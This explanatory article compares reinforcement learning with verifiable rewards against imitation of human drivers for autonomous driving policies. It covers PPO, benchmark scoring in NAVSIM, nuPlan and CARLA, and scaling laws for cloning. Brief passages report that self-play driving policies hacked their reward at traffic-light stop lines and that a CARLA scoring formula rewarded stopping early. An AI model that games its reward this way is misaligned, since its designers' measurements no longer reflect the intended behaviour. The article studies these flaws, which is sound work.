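# Reinforcement learning with verifiable outcomes for driving, compared with imitation of human drivers

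## Driving policies, human demonstrations and rewards

A driving policy is the learned function that maps what a car observes to what it does next. The two main ways to train one are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning lets the policy drive, nearly always in a simulator, and makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely. The reward is a number that a reward function computes from each moment of driving. Researchers build this function mostly from verifiable outcomes, which are results that a program can compute from the scene without human judgement, such as a collision, a departure from the road, or progress (how far the car has travelled along its assigned route).

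Imitation became the dominant method once large sets of recorded human driving were available. Since then, simulated experience has become very quick to generate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of current simulators at 300,000 to 20 million steps per second on a single consumer graphics card. At ten steps per second of driving, even the lower figure is about eight hours of driving for every second of computing.

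### Driving as a sequence of decisions

A simulator divides driving into short steps, typically a tenth of a second each. At step $t$ the policy receives an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$. The simulator then advances every vehicle and pedestrian by one step and returns the next observation. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of the same name, with hand-built 3D towns, for research on urban driving. An action in CARLA consists of three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake.

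The observation can be a camera image or privileged state, meaning exact positions, speeds and map data that the simulator already holds. Much of the reinforcement learning discussed below uses privileged state, which saves the computation needed to render images and keeps perception out of the comparison. Even privileged state does not include where the other drivers intend to go.

The notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ stands for the probability that the policy $\pi$, a neural network with weights $\theta$, assigns to action $a$ after observing $o$. A trajectory is the whole run of observations and actions from the start of a drive to its end. Each step of it carries a reward $r_t$, and the return is the sum of those rewards with later ones counted for less:

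$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards receive in training. At ten steps a second, a crash five seconds away keeps about 61 percent of its weight with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only half a percent with $\gamma = 0.9$, where it would have little effect on training.

### Two training objectives

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, takes a set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded observations, each paired with the action the human took, and looks for the weights that make those actions most likely. Reinforcement learning looks for the weights with the highest expected return $G$.

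$$\text{Behavioural cloning:}\quad \max_\theta \sum_{(o,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[G]$$

The sum in behavioural cloning runs over situations that a human driver met, which the policy's actions cannot change. The expectation in reinforcement learning runs over drives that the policy itself produces, so a policy that drifts towards the kerb is also trained in situations where the car is too near it. In cloning, an action counts as good if a human took it, whereas in reinforcement learning only the rewards that follow matter, whether or not a human would have done the same.

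Cloning needs recordings of human drivers, and its objective is the same whatever the drivers were trying to do. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and published ones vary a good deal. Cornelisse and colleagues give +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The 2017 CARLA experiments used a weighted sum of five terms, which rewarded speed and distance travelled towards the goal and penalised collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane.

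### How PPO changes a policy

The main self-play studies of driving maximise return with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The current policy drives for a while in many simulated worlds at once. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. Subtracting this estimate from the return that actually followed gives the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is positive when an action turned out better than expected. The update raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

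The size of each change has a limit. Write $\rho_t$ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho_t$ off at the two bounds and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy braked in some situation with probability 0.30 and braking worked out well. Raising that probability to 0.36 improves the objective, and raising it further adds nothing until the next round of driving. The reason for the limit is that the advantages come from the old policy's drives and are a poor guide to a very different policy. It matters in practice: on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping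 at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

PPO learns very little from most driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that orderly driving in a straight line soon makes up most of the collected experience. The critic predicts the return from this driving accurately, so the advantage is close to zero and the policy barely changes. The paper's training system, Gigaflow, therefore discards up to 80 percent of the samples and trains on those in which the action made a difference.

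### A double-parked van

In one example, a delivery van has double-parked in the car's lane on a street with one lane in each direction, and two cars are coming the other way. In the recording, the human driver slows down, lets both cars pass, crosses the centre line, drives round the van and returns to the lane.

Behavioural cloning turns this into a few hundred pairs of observation and action. The human braked when the van was ahead and a car was approaching, and steered left when the opposite lane was clear. From many such recordings, the policy also learns things that nobody wrote down, such as how far behind the van to stop to leave room to steer out again, or how long a gap people wait for. But hardly any recorded driver pulled out in front of an oncoming car, so the policy learns that people don't do this but not what would happen if it did. If it stops a metre closer to the van than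 any recorded driver, it has no example to follow, and small errors of this kind can compound.

Imitation can also fail when drivers respond differently to the same situation. Suppose half of them wait and half swerve to squeeze through. A policy that assigns probabilities to distinct actions will choose each action half of the time. Many cloned policies instead output a single steering value and are trained to minimise its squared error, one of the two standard choices that *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes. The best fit is then the average of the two responses, a partial swerve that no driver made.

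Reinforcement learning starts from a policy that acts more or less at random and hits the van. Under the +1/−1 reward, a collision earns −1, waiting behind the van forever earns 0, and getting past earns 1, with later rewards discounted more. So the policy learns to pass, and its own crashes teach it which gaps are too small. The risk it accepts depends on the rewards and the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, with ten steps per second, and the car reaches the goal in ten seconds if it goes now or thirteen if it waits safely. Waiting has a return of $0.99^{130} \approx 0.27$. Going now has a return of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ if it succeeds and $-0.99^{20} \approx -0.82$ if the car crashes after two seconds. Going now therefore has the higher expected return whenever the chance of a collision is below about 8 percent. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the threshold drops to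 about 1.4 percent. The designers didn't choose these thresholds deliberately, and no sensible driver would accept either risk to save three seconds.

A richer reward can create a different problem. If it penalizes overlap with the opposite lane, as in the CARLA experiments, a heavy enough penalty makes it best to wait behind the van until the episode ends. Neither reward includes a term for the oncoming driver, who may have to brake hard. If the simulated traffic always brakes in time, the policy receives no penalty for forcing it to brake.

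### Open loop, closed loop and the other cars

An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with the recording but never carries the plan out, so it doesn't have to predict how other cars would respond. The usual measure is the average distance between the planned positions and the human's, which can be badly misleading. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by one of the organisers of a driving benchmark, gives the example of a recorded drive at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h has an average error of 18.75 metres, while one that stays at 100 km/h but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an average error of 0.90 metres.

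In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator with 1,282 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A network trained to predict the human's path scored 86 out of 100 in open loop and 50 in closed loop. A simple rule-based planner scored 38 in open loop and 76 in closed loop. Of the two, the planner that agreed more closely with the recorded driving did worse in closed loop.

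A closed-loop simulation needs a way to move the other road users. Log replay repeats their recorded movements, regardless of what anyone else does. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024), which describes nuPlan, says that such a simulation quickly diverges from reality once the tested car departs from what the human did. If the tested car stops for a van sooner than the human did, for example, the replayed car behind may drive into the tested car. Benchmarks therefore often count only at-fault collisions, those that the scoring rule attributes to the tested car.

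The common alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic research that sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and its gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,\big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v_0$ the target speed, $s^*$ the safety margin and $\delta$ a constant. On an empty road the car accelerates until it nears $v_0$; as the gap shrinks towards $s^*$, it eases off and then brakes. The formula does not cover steering. IDM cars follow the centre of their lane in nuPlan and the recorded path in Waymax. *Waymax*, by Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), introduced this fast simulator, which uses real scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, by Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), introduced the dataset. It holds more than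 100,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, that were recorded in six US cities and selected for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns.

An oncoming human driver would often move towards the kerb to let the car round the van. IDM cars in nuPlan cannot do this. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with learned cars that can move aside and change lanes. The choice of traffic affects scores considerably. In the 2023 comparison, the human drivers' own recorded paths scored 94 among replayed traffic but 80 among IDM traffic, because the drivers had been responding to cars that behaved differently from the IDM cars.

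Another option is self-play, in which copies of the policy control the other road users, so the traffic improves as the policy does. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for policies that drive from cameras and other sensors, leaves out reactions between the policy and other road users. It fixes the policy's plan for four seconds and scores the simulated result for safety, progress and comfort.

### Three positions

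Some researchers hold that human recordings should remain the main training signal because they already contain the conventions of the road. Others hold that rewarding outcomes is enough. The clearest example is Gigaflow, a policy trained with PPO in self-play without any human driving data. *DriveZero* (2026) also trains a policy by reward, among a mixture of log-replay and IDM vehicles. A third group combines the two signals. Some clone human driving first and then improve the policy with reinforcement learning. Cornelisse and colleagues instead run self-play from scratch and pull the policy towards a fixed anchor policy cloned from as little as 30 minutes of human driving.

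Supporters of reinforcement learning and of imitation disagree partly about whether anyone can write down a reward for good driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that self-play policies trained on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu hacked their reward at traffic-light stop lines, collecting reward or escaping a penalty through behaviour the designers had not intended. The policies also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which matters for whether people could share a road with such a car. Supporters of reinforcement learning expect it to surpass human drivers, which imitation offers no obvious way to do. Whether it has done so depends on the test and the traffic in it. Most of these results come from simulators, many of which give the policy privileged state information, so the two sides also disagree about how much will carry over to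 real roads.

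## Which driving outcomes a program can check

The term "verifiable reward" comes from the training of language models. A model answers a mathematics problem, and a short program computes the reward by comparing the final answer with the known solution. No grade is needed from a person or from a network trained to predict a person's grade. Driving has no known solution to compare against, so the program uses the geometry of the scene, meaning the outlines of the cars, lanes and kerbs at every tenth of a second. From these it can compute whether two outlines overlap or whether a corner of the car has left the road.

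Some driving research uses the term "verifiable" differently, for answers checked against an answer key. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes to train a language model that accepts images. The model earned 2 points for choosing the right option and lost 1 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on 5,519 test questions rose from 73.8 to 75.4 percent. The program checked which option the model picked and, for a smaller part of the reward, the form of the answer. It did not check the reasoning, so a right answer reached for a bad reason could earn the full reward. Routine questions also counted as much as dangerous ones. Accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points on ordinary perception and prediction and fell by 1.8 on safety-critical prediction, although that fall amounts to 12 of 659 questions and could be chance.

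In *CritiqueDriveVLM*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards of this kind are often sparse or unreliable in open-ended driving. They replace these rewards with what they call a verifier, a neural network that grades another model's reasoning for perception, logic and safety. Because the verifier is itself a learned model, it makes the kinds of mistakes learned models make, so its grades are not verifiable in the sense used here.

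### Where the comparison with mathematics holds

Like checks on arithmetic, geometric checks take little computation and give the same result every time. For *FlowR2A* (2026), a planner that learns from scored paths, 32 machines took about a day to score 8,192 candidate paths in each of about 103,000 recorded scenes. That is more than 800 million paths, far more than people could grade.

Checking a driving plan differs from checking a sum because other drivers slow down or speed up in response to the car. NAVSIM avoids this problem by moving everyone else exactly as recorded for four seconds. Its score therefore measures a plan against a fixed future, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out. A merge can count as a collision even if a real driver would have made room.

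The scene data can also be wrong. NAVSIM's map has small gaps between neighbouring patches of road, and *FlowR2A* reports that these sometimes make the off-road check fail when the car is still on the road. A policy trained on this check then learns to avoid drivable parts of the road.

Finally, one drive can be safer but slower than another, whereas a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. The planner in *FlowR2A* takes a target score as an input, and its results show this trade-off. Raising the target from 0.90 to 1.00 raised the progress score from 75.9 to 88.4 out of 100, but lowered the score for avoiding near misses from 96.4 to 92.6 and the score for avoiding collisions from 98.9 to 98.0. Somebody has to decide how much progress is worth a near miss, and a program can't check that decision.

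### How the checks work

In NAVSIM, the policy submits a plan for the next four seconds as eight positions, half a second apart. A controller then steers a simple model of a car along the plan. The checks run on the resulting 41 states, a tenth of a second apart, so a plan with an impossible swerve is scored only on what the model car could do.

The collision check tests whether the car's outline overlaps any other outline at each step. If the tested car is at fault under the rules, the score is 0 for hitting a road user and 0.5 for hitting a static object. The drivable-area check gives 0 if any corner of the car is outside the mapped road at any step. nuPlan's version allows a corner to be up to 0.3 metres outside, according to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025).

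Time to collision checks for near misses. It projects the car forward at its current speed and heading for about a second and looks for a collision in that time. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives the nuPlan limit as 0.95 seconds. A car doing 12 metres per second fails when it is 10 metres from a stopped van, because it would arrive in 0.83 seconds. At 13 metres it has 1.08 seconds and passes. The result is 0 or 1, so a margin of 1.1 seconds scores the same as a margin of 5 seconds.

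Progress is the distance covered along the route, divided by a reference distance. In nuPlan, the reference is the distance the human driver covered. In NAVSIM, it is a rule-based planner's estimate of how far a car could safely have driven, so copying the human perfectly doesn't guarantee the maximum score.

The comfort check compares acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning with fixed limits. *FlowR2A* reports that NAVSIM's original version passes almost every plan. The second version corrects this by adding the last 1.5 seconds of real driving to the start of the plan, which exposes any jolt where the two join. The original check is so lenient that near-perfect scores on it are weak evidence for *NAVSIM*'s interpretation that policies learn smooth driving from human data.

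nuPlan scores driving direction by how far the car moves against the flow of traffic within one second. More than 2 metres halves the score, and more than 6 metres reduces it to zero. Six metres in a second is about 22 km/h. A car that uses the opposite lane to pass a double-parked van can therefore score zero at 25 km/h, even on an empty street, but lose nothing at 7 km/h.

A program can also use simple geometry to check whether the car's outline enters a stretch of lane while its light is red. Determining the light's colour is harder. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues inferred it from the other traffic. They took cars crossing a junction as a sign of a green light and cars braking or waiting as a sign of a red one, and they labelled lanes without cars "unknown". On about 1,000 hand-labelled frames, the method was right 68.7 percent of the time. An off-the-shelf camera detector reached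 66.4 percent and found far fewer lights.

### One score from several checks

NAVSIM combines five of these checks into the Predictive Driver Model score, or PDMS. The name comes from a rule-based planner that uses the same function to choose among candidate paths. *NAVSIM* defines the score for one scene as

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

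NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable-area compliance, EP for the car's progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero.

In an invented scene, the road bends to the right and the reference planner covers 40 metres in four seconds. One car takes the bend slowly and covers 24 metres. Another covers 38 metres but cuts the corner, and its front wheel clips the kerb for a tenth of a second. A third car starts stationary and does not move.

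| | Slow and safe | Faster, clips the kerb | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DAC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EP | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| TTC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PDMS | 0.83 | 0 | 0.58 |

Without the kerb, the faster car would have scored 0.98. Instead it gets zero, the same as a car that drives across the pavement, so the score doesn't show that it was nearly right. The stationary car gets 0.58 for doing nothing on a clear road. A car that makes full progress with one near miss also gets 0.58, because progress and time to collision have the same weight.

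The checks have to be multiplied within each scene before averaging across scenes. Suppose a policy is tested on two scenes and collides in one and leaves the road in the other. Its score is zero in both, but its NC and DAC each average 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give a score of up to 0.25. *S2Planner* warns against this shortcut. An average also doesn't show how a policy fails, so *nuPlan-R* supplements nuPlan's combined score with the share of scenes that score above zero and the share in which every core check scores above 0.5.

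The weights of 5, 5 and 2 follow an earlier nuPlan contest. *NAVSIM* reports that equal weights would not have changed the top three places in its own first contest, so the exact values may matter little for ranking. The weights have more effect on how a car drives. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to predict each sub-score separately and then choose the path with the best weighted total. Changing the weights made the same kind of planner either faster and more aggressive or more passive.

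PDMS was designed as a test, but researchers also train on it. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) uses it directly as a reward, along with a reward for plans that end close to where the human driver ended up.

### Why distance from the human's path misleads

Before scores like PDMS, the usual test for camera-based policies was average distance from the recorded path. In the example from KE:SAI, a swerve off the road has a much smaller error by this measure than a harmless reduction in speed. A simplified NAVSIM score ranks the slower plan higher, at 0.70 compared with 0 for the swerve.

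Distance from the recorded human path weights errors in all directions equally. A car driving 30 km/h slower than the human did falls behind by 8.3 metres every second, which is harmless on a clear road, while moving 1.8 metres sideways can put it on the verge. It also counts any departure from that path as an error, so a policy that reasonably waits instead of taking the gap the human took gets a large error.

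A policy can get a low error even without camera input. *NAVSIM* reports that such a network matched the best published errors on nuScenes, an older dataset in which about three quarters of the scenes are simple straight driving. On NAVSIM's harder scenes, a similar network that receives only the car's own motion and a direction to turn scores 65.6, against about 84 for policies with cameras. The same paper compared 151 planners and found that PDMS agreed better than distance with nuPlan's closed-loop score, for every type of planner. This is good evidence against distance as a measure, but weaker evidence that PDMS captures good driving, because the closed-loop score uses nearly the same checks.

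### What resists checking

A program can tell from the geometry whether two cars touched, but deciding who was at fault requires a judgement about what each driver should have done. Benchmarks replace that judgement with a rule about positions. In nuPlan, the tested car is at fault if it hits a stopped vehicle or something in front of it, or if it hits a car in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is stationary. Log replay requires some exemption like this because replayed cars cannot brake for the tested car.

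The same exemption excuses bad driving. A car can move into a lane just ahead of a much faster one, straighten up and then get hit from behind. Most people would blame the car that cut in, but the rule treats this as a rear-end collision and imposes no penalty. NAVSIM's time-to-collision check uses the same fault rules, so it doesn't penalize the cut-in either. *NAVSIM* states that its score gives little importance to what happens behind the car, and suggests that this may be why policies with rear-facing sensors barely outscore one with only a wide front view.

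Yielding is harder still to check, because a program would need to know who had priority and what the other driver would have done if the tested car had not been there. Priority depends partly on local custom. For example, Karnchanachari and colleagues mention that drivers in Pittsburgh have their own order of precedence for left turns. A simulator could run the scene again without the tested car to measure how much it delayed the other driver, but the measurement would only be as accurate as the simulator's model of human drivers. CARLA does penalise failure to yield to an emergency vehicle, which always has priority.

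Courtesy is mostly unscored. If the car pulls out around the double-parked van and an oncoming driver has to brake hard, its PDMS does not drop as long as the time to collision stays above the limit. The comfort term in PDMS covers only the tested car's passengers.

Sensible caution is hard to check because its benefit usually doesn't show. If no child appears, a driver who slows down beside parked cars in case one steps out looks the same as a driver who is slow for no reason. A planner can learn this caution from a reward only if the simulator sometimes sends a child into the road. Scores can also reward too much caution. Karnchanachari and colleagues say that nuPlan's metrics favour conservative driving, and that a planner which only avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a person. CARLA, by contrast, penalises a car that is much slower than nearby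 traffic, whatever the reason.

NAVSIM's second version handles exceptions by running the human driver's recorded path through the same checks. If the human fails a check in a scene, every policy passes it there. A policy can then cross the centre line to get round the van if the human did. But if the human's tyre touched the kerb, a policy that mounts the pavement in that scene also avoids the penalty. *DriveReward* (2026) instead supplements PDMS with a learned network's scores for legality and for following the navigation command. This covers more of what people mean by good driving, but a program can no longer verify the whole reward.

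### Benchmarks that disagree

Even where a program can check an outcome, benchmarks differ on how much it should count. nuPlan's closed-loop score for a scene, as Karnchanachari and colleagues define it, has four gates and a weighted average:

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{MP} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 4\,\text{SL} + 2\,\text{C}}{16}$$

DDC is driving direction and SL is the speed limit. MP, for "making progress", is 0 if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance the human did. Published versions of this score vary. *More Than Meets the Eye?* includes driving direction in the average with a weight of 5 out of 21, so driving into oncoming traffic removes less than a quarter of the score instead of all of it.

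The CARLA Leaderboard, a public contest in the CARLA simulator, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives that factor as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their severity: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. One red light therefore leaves 71 percent of the score, and one collision with a vehicle leaves 59 percent.

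The previous scoring formula, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by 0.7 for every red light run and by 0.6 for every collision with a vehicle. A policy that ran one red light in each tenth of the route would therefore score 10.3 if it stopped after three tenths and 2.8 if it finished. Entrants noticed that a policy could score higher by stopping early, and CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. The same policy now scores 13.6 if it stops at that point and 20 if it finishes.

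The table gives the best score, out of 1, that a drive can still reach after each event. EPDMS, the extended score in NAVSIM's second version, adds gates for red lights and driving direction.

| Event | nuPlan | PDMS | EPDMS | CARLA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a vehicle | 0 if at fault | 0 if at fault | 0 if at fault | 0.59 |
| Runs a red light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Leaves the road | 0 | 0 | 0 | loses that stretch of route |
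| Breaks the speed limit | 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stands still on a clear road | 0 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0 |

Running a red light doesn't affect two of the four scores, reduces the third by more than a quarter and reduces the fourth to zero. A policy trained on nuPlan's score has no reason to stop at a red light except to avoid crossing traffic. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward for CARLA in which running a red light and colliding both end the drive and carry the same penalty.

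nuPlan's omission has something to be said for it, because its labels for the lights are so often wrong. NAVSIM uses data from nuPlan, and a gate turns each wrong label into a possible zero for lawful driving. In practice, the gate seldom closes. Kirby and colleagues note that their planner does very well on the red-light check although its training score did not include it. But in the results they list for the unmodified recorded scenes, a planner that simply holds its speed and heading, without looking at anything, scores 99.3 out of 100 on the same check. Hardly any of those four-second scenes can therefore test whether a policy stops for a red light.

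## The case for learning from human drivers

A policy cloned from human drivers stops at red lights because the drivers in the recordings stopped, so nobody has to decide whether running a red light should lower a score by 29 percent or reduce it to zero. The recordings also show how people take turns at a junction, how far they pull over for an oncoming car and when they give up waiting. The benchmarks' checks cover almost none of this. Writing such habits down as rules would take a very long list that would differ from city to city.

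Wayve, a London company that supplies a learned driving system to carmakers, makes a similar argument against hand-written rules. Its vice president of AI says in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict, whereas human drivers "adapt conservatively when they do not know what comes next". A reward function is also a set of hand-written rules, so the argument applies to rewards, though less strongly, because a reward leaves open how the car should drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in about a dozen cities, told the same reporter that learned models alone cannot guarantee safety at scale. It keeps coded rules and maps alongside them.

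Cloning needs recordings, but no reward function and no simulator in which other drivers respond. The training examples stay fixed while the policy changes, so training is stable without precautions such as PPO's clipping. *RoaD* (2025) calls reinforcement learning impractical for end-to-end policies, which go straight from sensor data to a driving plan, because rewards are brittle, and safe exploration and realistic simulation are too expensive. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), who oppose cloning, found in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that reinforcement learning from images took too much computation for a large network. They instead used rewards to train a small policy on privileged state, then trained the camera policy to imitate it.

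### From ALVINN to ChauffeurNet

Imitation is the oldest way of training a neural network to drive. Pomerleau's ALVINN (1989) was a shallow network that followed a road using camera and laser range data. In 2016, researchers at NVIDIA steered a car with a much deeper network that used only camera images. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, then trained a network at Waymo to imitate human driving from 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. A separate perception system gave the network a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, so it didn't have to interpret camera images.

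Cloning alone still failed on a narrow street with a vehicle parked at the side, much like the one with the double-parked van, where the policy got stuck or hit the vehicle instead of edging past. Bansal and his colleagues altered some of the recorded paths and added penalties for bad outcomes, and the resulting network drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. They conceded that highly interactive situations such as merging might need reinforcement learning.

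### Waymo's scaling laws

Seven years later, Waymo had about 300 times as much driving data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of it, or 5.6 million miles, to measure how cloning improves with scale. In each example, the network uses five seconds of history to predict how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds. It chooses each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Its loss is the behavioural cloning objective with the sign reversed.

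They trained 84 networks, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, at seven budgets of computation. On a fixed budget a small network can see many examples and a large one only a few, and the loss is lowest somewhere in between. The best number of parameters $N$ and of training examples $D$ grew with the budget $C$ as

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. It is about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model trained with the same computation, which makes it easier to run in a car.

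The loss followed $L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$, where $C$ is computation, $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computation does not lower. Baniodeh and colleagues think the floor more likely comes from limited data, overlapping examples and the coarse description of the scene than from the part of human driving that nobody could predict.

They also ran closed-loop tests, because a lower loss is only useful if the car drives better. After a short fine-tuning to follow a route, each network drove for 30 seconds at a time among replayed cars and cars controlled by cloned policies. It sampled 128 plans ten times a second and began to carry out the one closest on average to the others. An adjustment to this process made the networks about equally assertive. Failures fell steadily as the training budget grew.

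This can be true even though Dauner and colleagues found that their network agreed well with recorded driving but drove badly in closed loop. They compared different kinds of planner, while the Waymo group changed only the scale of one kind. A better fit to recordings can be a sign that a larger version of the same network will drive better without being a good guide to whether it will beat a rule-based planner.

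A more important limit for the comparison with reinforcement learning is that the closed-loop test counted a run as a failure if the car collided or if it travelled significantly less far, or significantly further, than the human had. A policy that safely passed the van ten seconds before the recorded driver did could fail. The test therefore shows that larger clones stay closer to human driving for half a minute, but the failure count does not separate collisions from differences in distance. The budgets also cover too small a range to establish that failures follow a power law.

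More data may be easier to get than it seems, because a recording of one car's trip also captures the driving of everyone nearby. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on those other road users and then had them predict the Waymo car's movements. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. Waymo's cars recorded all of this data, though, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

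*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found a similar trend in public data, with significant gains from larger models on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. However, Baniodeh and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which the largest models overfitted.

### A policy trained in a day

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), published in November, suggests that imitation no longer needs a company's resources. The policy has 68 million parameters and trains in under a day on eight H100 graphics processors. It learns from about 1,800 hours of public recordings, only a quarter more than the 60 days of driving used to train ChauffeurNet. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three points on the route ahead.

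Training has three stages, none of which uses reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches the image network to map the road and locate objects. Midtraining adds a planner, which receives the car's speed and learns to reproduce human paths. Posttraining, which for language models often includes reinforcement learning, here freezes the image network and teaches the planner to follow the route points. KE:SAI describes the whole process as "only imitation of human driving, without closed-loop fine-tuning".

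The policy did better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, although Alpamayo 1 had learned from 80,000 hours of driving. With the same weights, it roughly matched the best published imitation-only policy on each of six benchmarks. Because the benchmark comparison excludes policies trained with a reward, it doesn't show whether a reward would have helped.

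### Compounding error

The oldest objection to cloning concerns what happens after a small mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved shortly before. A drive lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost for a policy $\pi$. In the situations that the human driver $\pi^*$ meets, the clone picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$. Then

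$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 300$ (30 seconds at ten steps a second), the expected extra cost would be 0.3 if each mistake affected only one step. The bound allows 90, out of a possible 300. The policy can make a mistake at any of the $T$ steps, with probability $\epsilon$ each time, and a mistake can take the car somewhere no human drove. The error rate $\epsilon$ does not measure errors there, so the policy may then make a mistake at every remaining step.

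A bound describes the worst case, and real driving may produce far fewer mistakes. But Ross and colleagues cite a bad case, a prediction task in which an error persists until a second error happens to cancel it. Their formula for that task gives about 37 expected mistakes for the same two numbers, over a hundred times the naive figure.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with an ordinary clone and lets it drive. The human then says what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, and those answers join the training data. A new clone learns from the whole collection, drives in its turn, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, one of the clones satisfies

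$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that a single policy could reach over all the situations the clones got into, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over right after it.

With the same numbers, the middle term is $0.3u$ instead of 90. If a human could correct a drift towards the kerb with only two bad steps, $u$ is 2 and the term is 0.6. If the wrong action is to pull out in front of a lorry, the human who takes over can't undo it, so $u$ may approach 300 and the term returns to about 90. DAgger therefore helps a great deal with drift but hardly at all with mistakes that are already fatal. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's benefit, because the clones encounter more varied situations than the human does and $\epsilon_N$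 may well be higher than 0.001.

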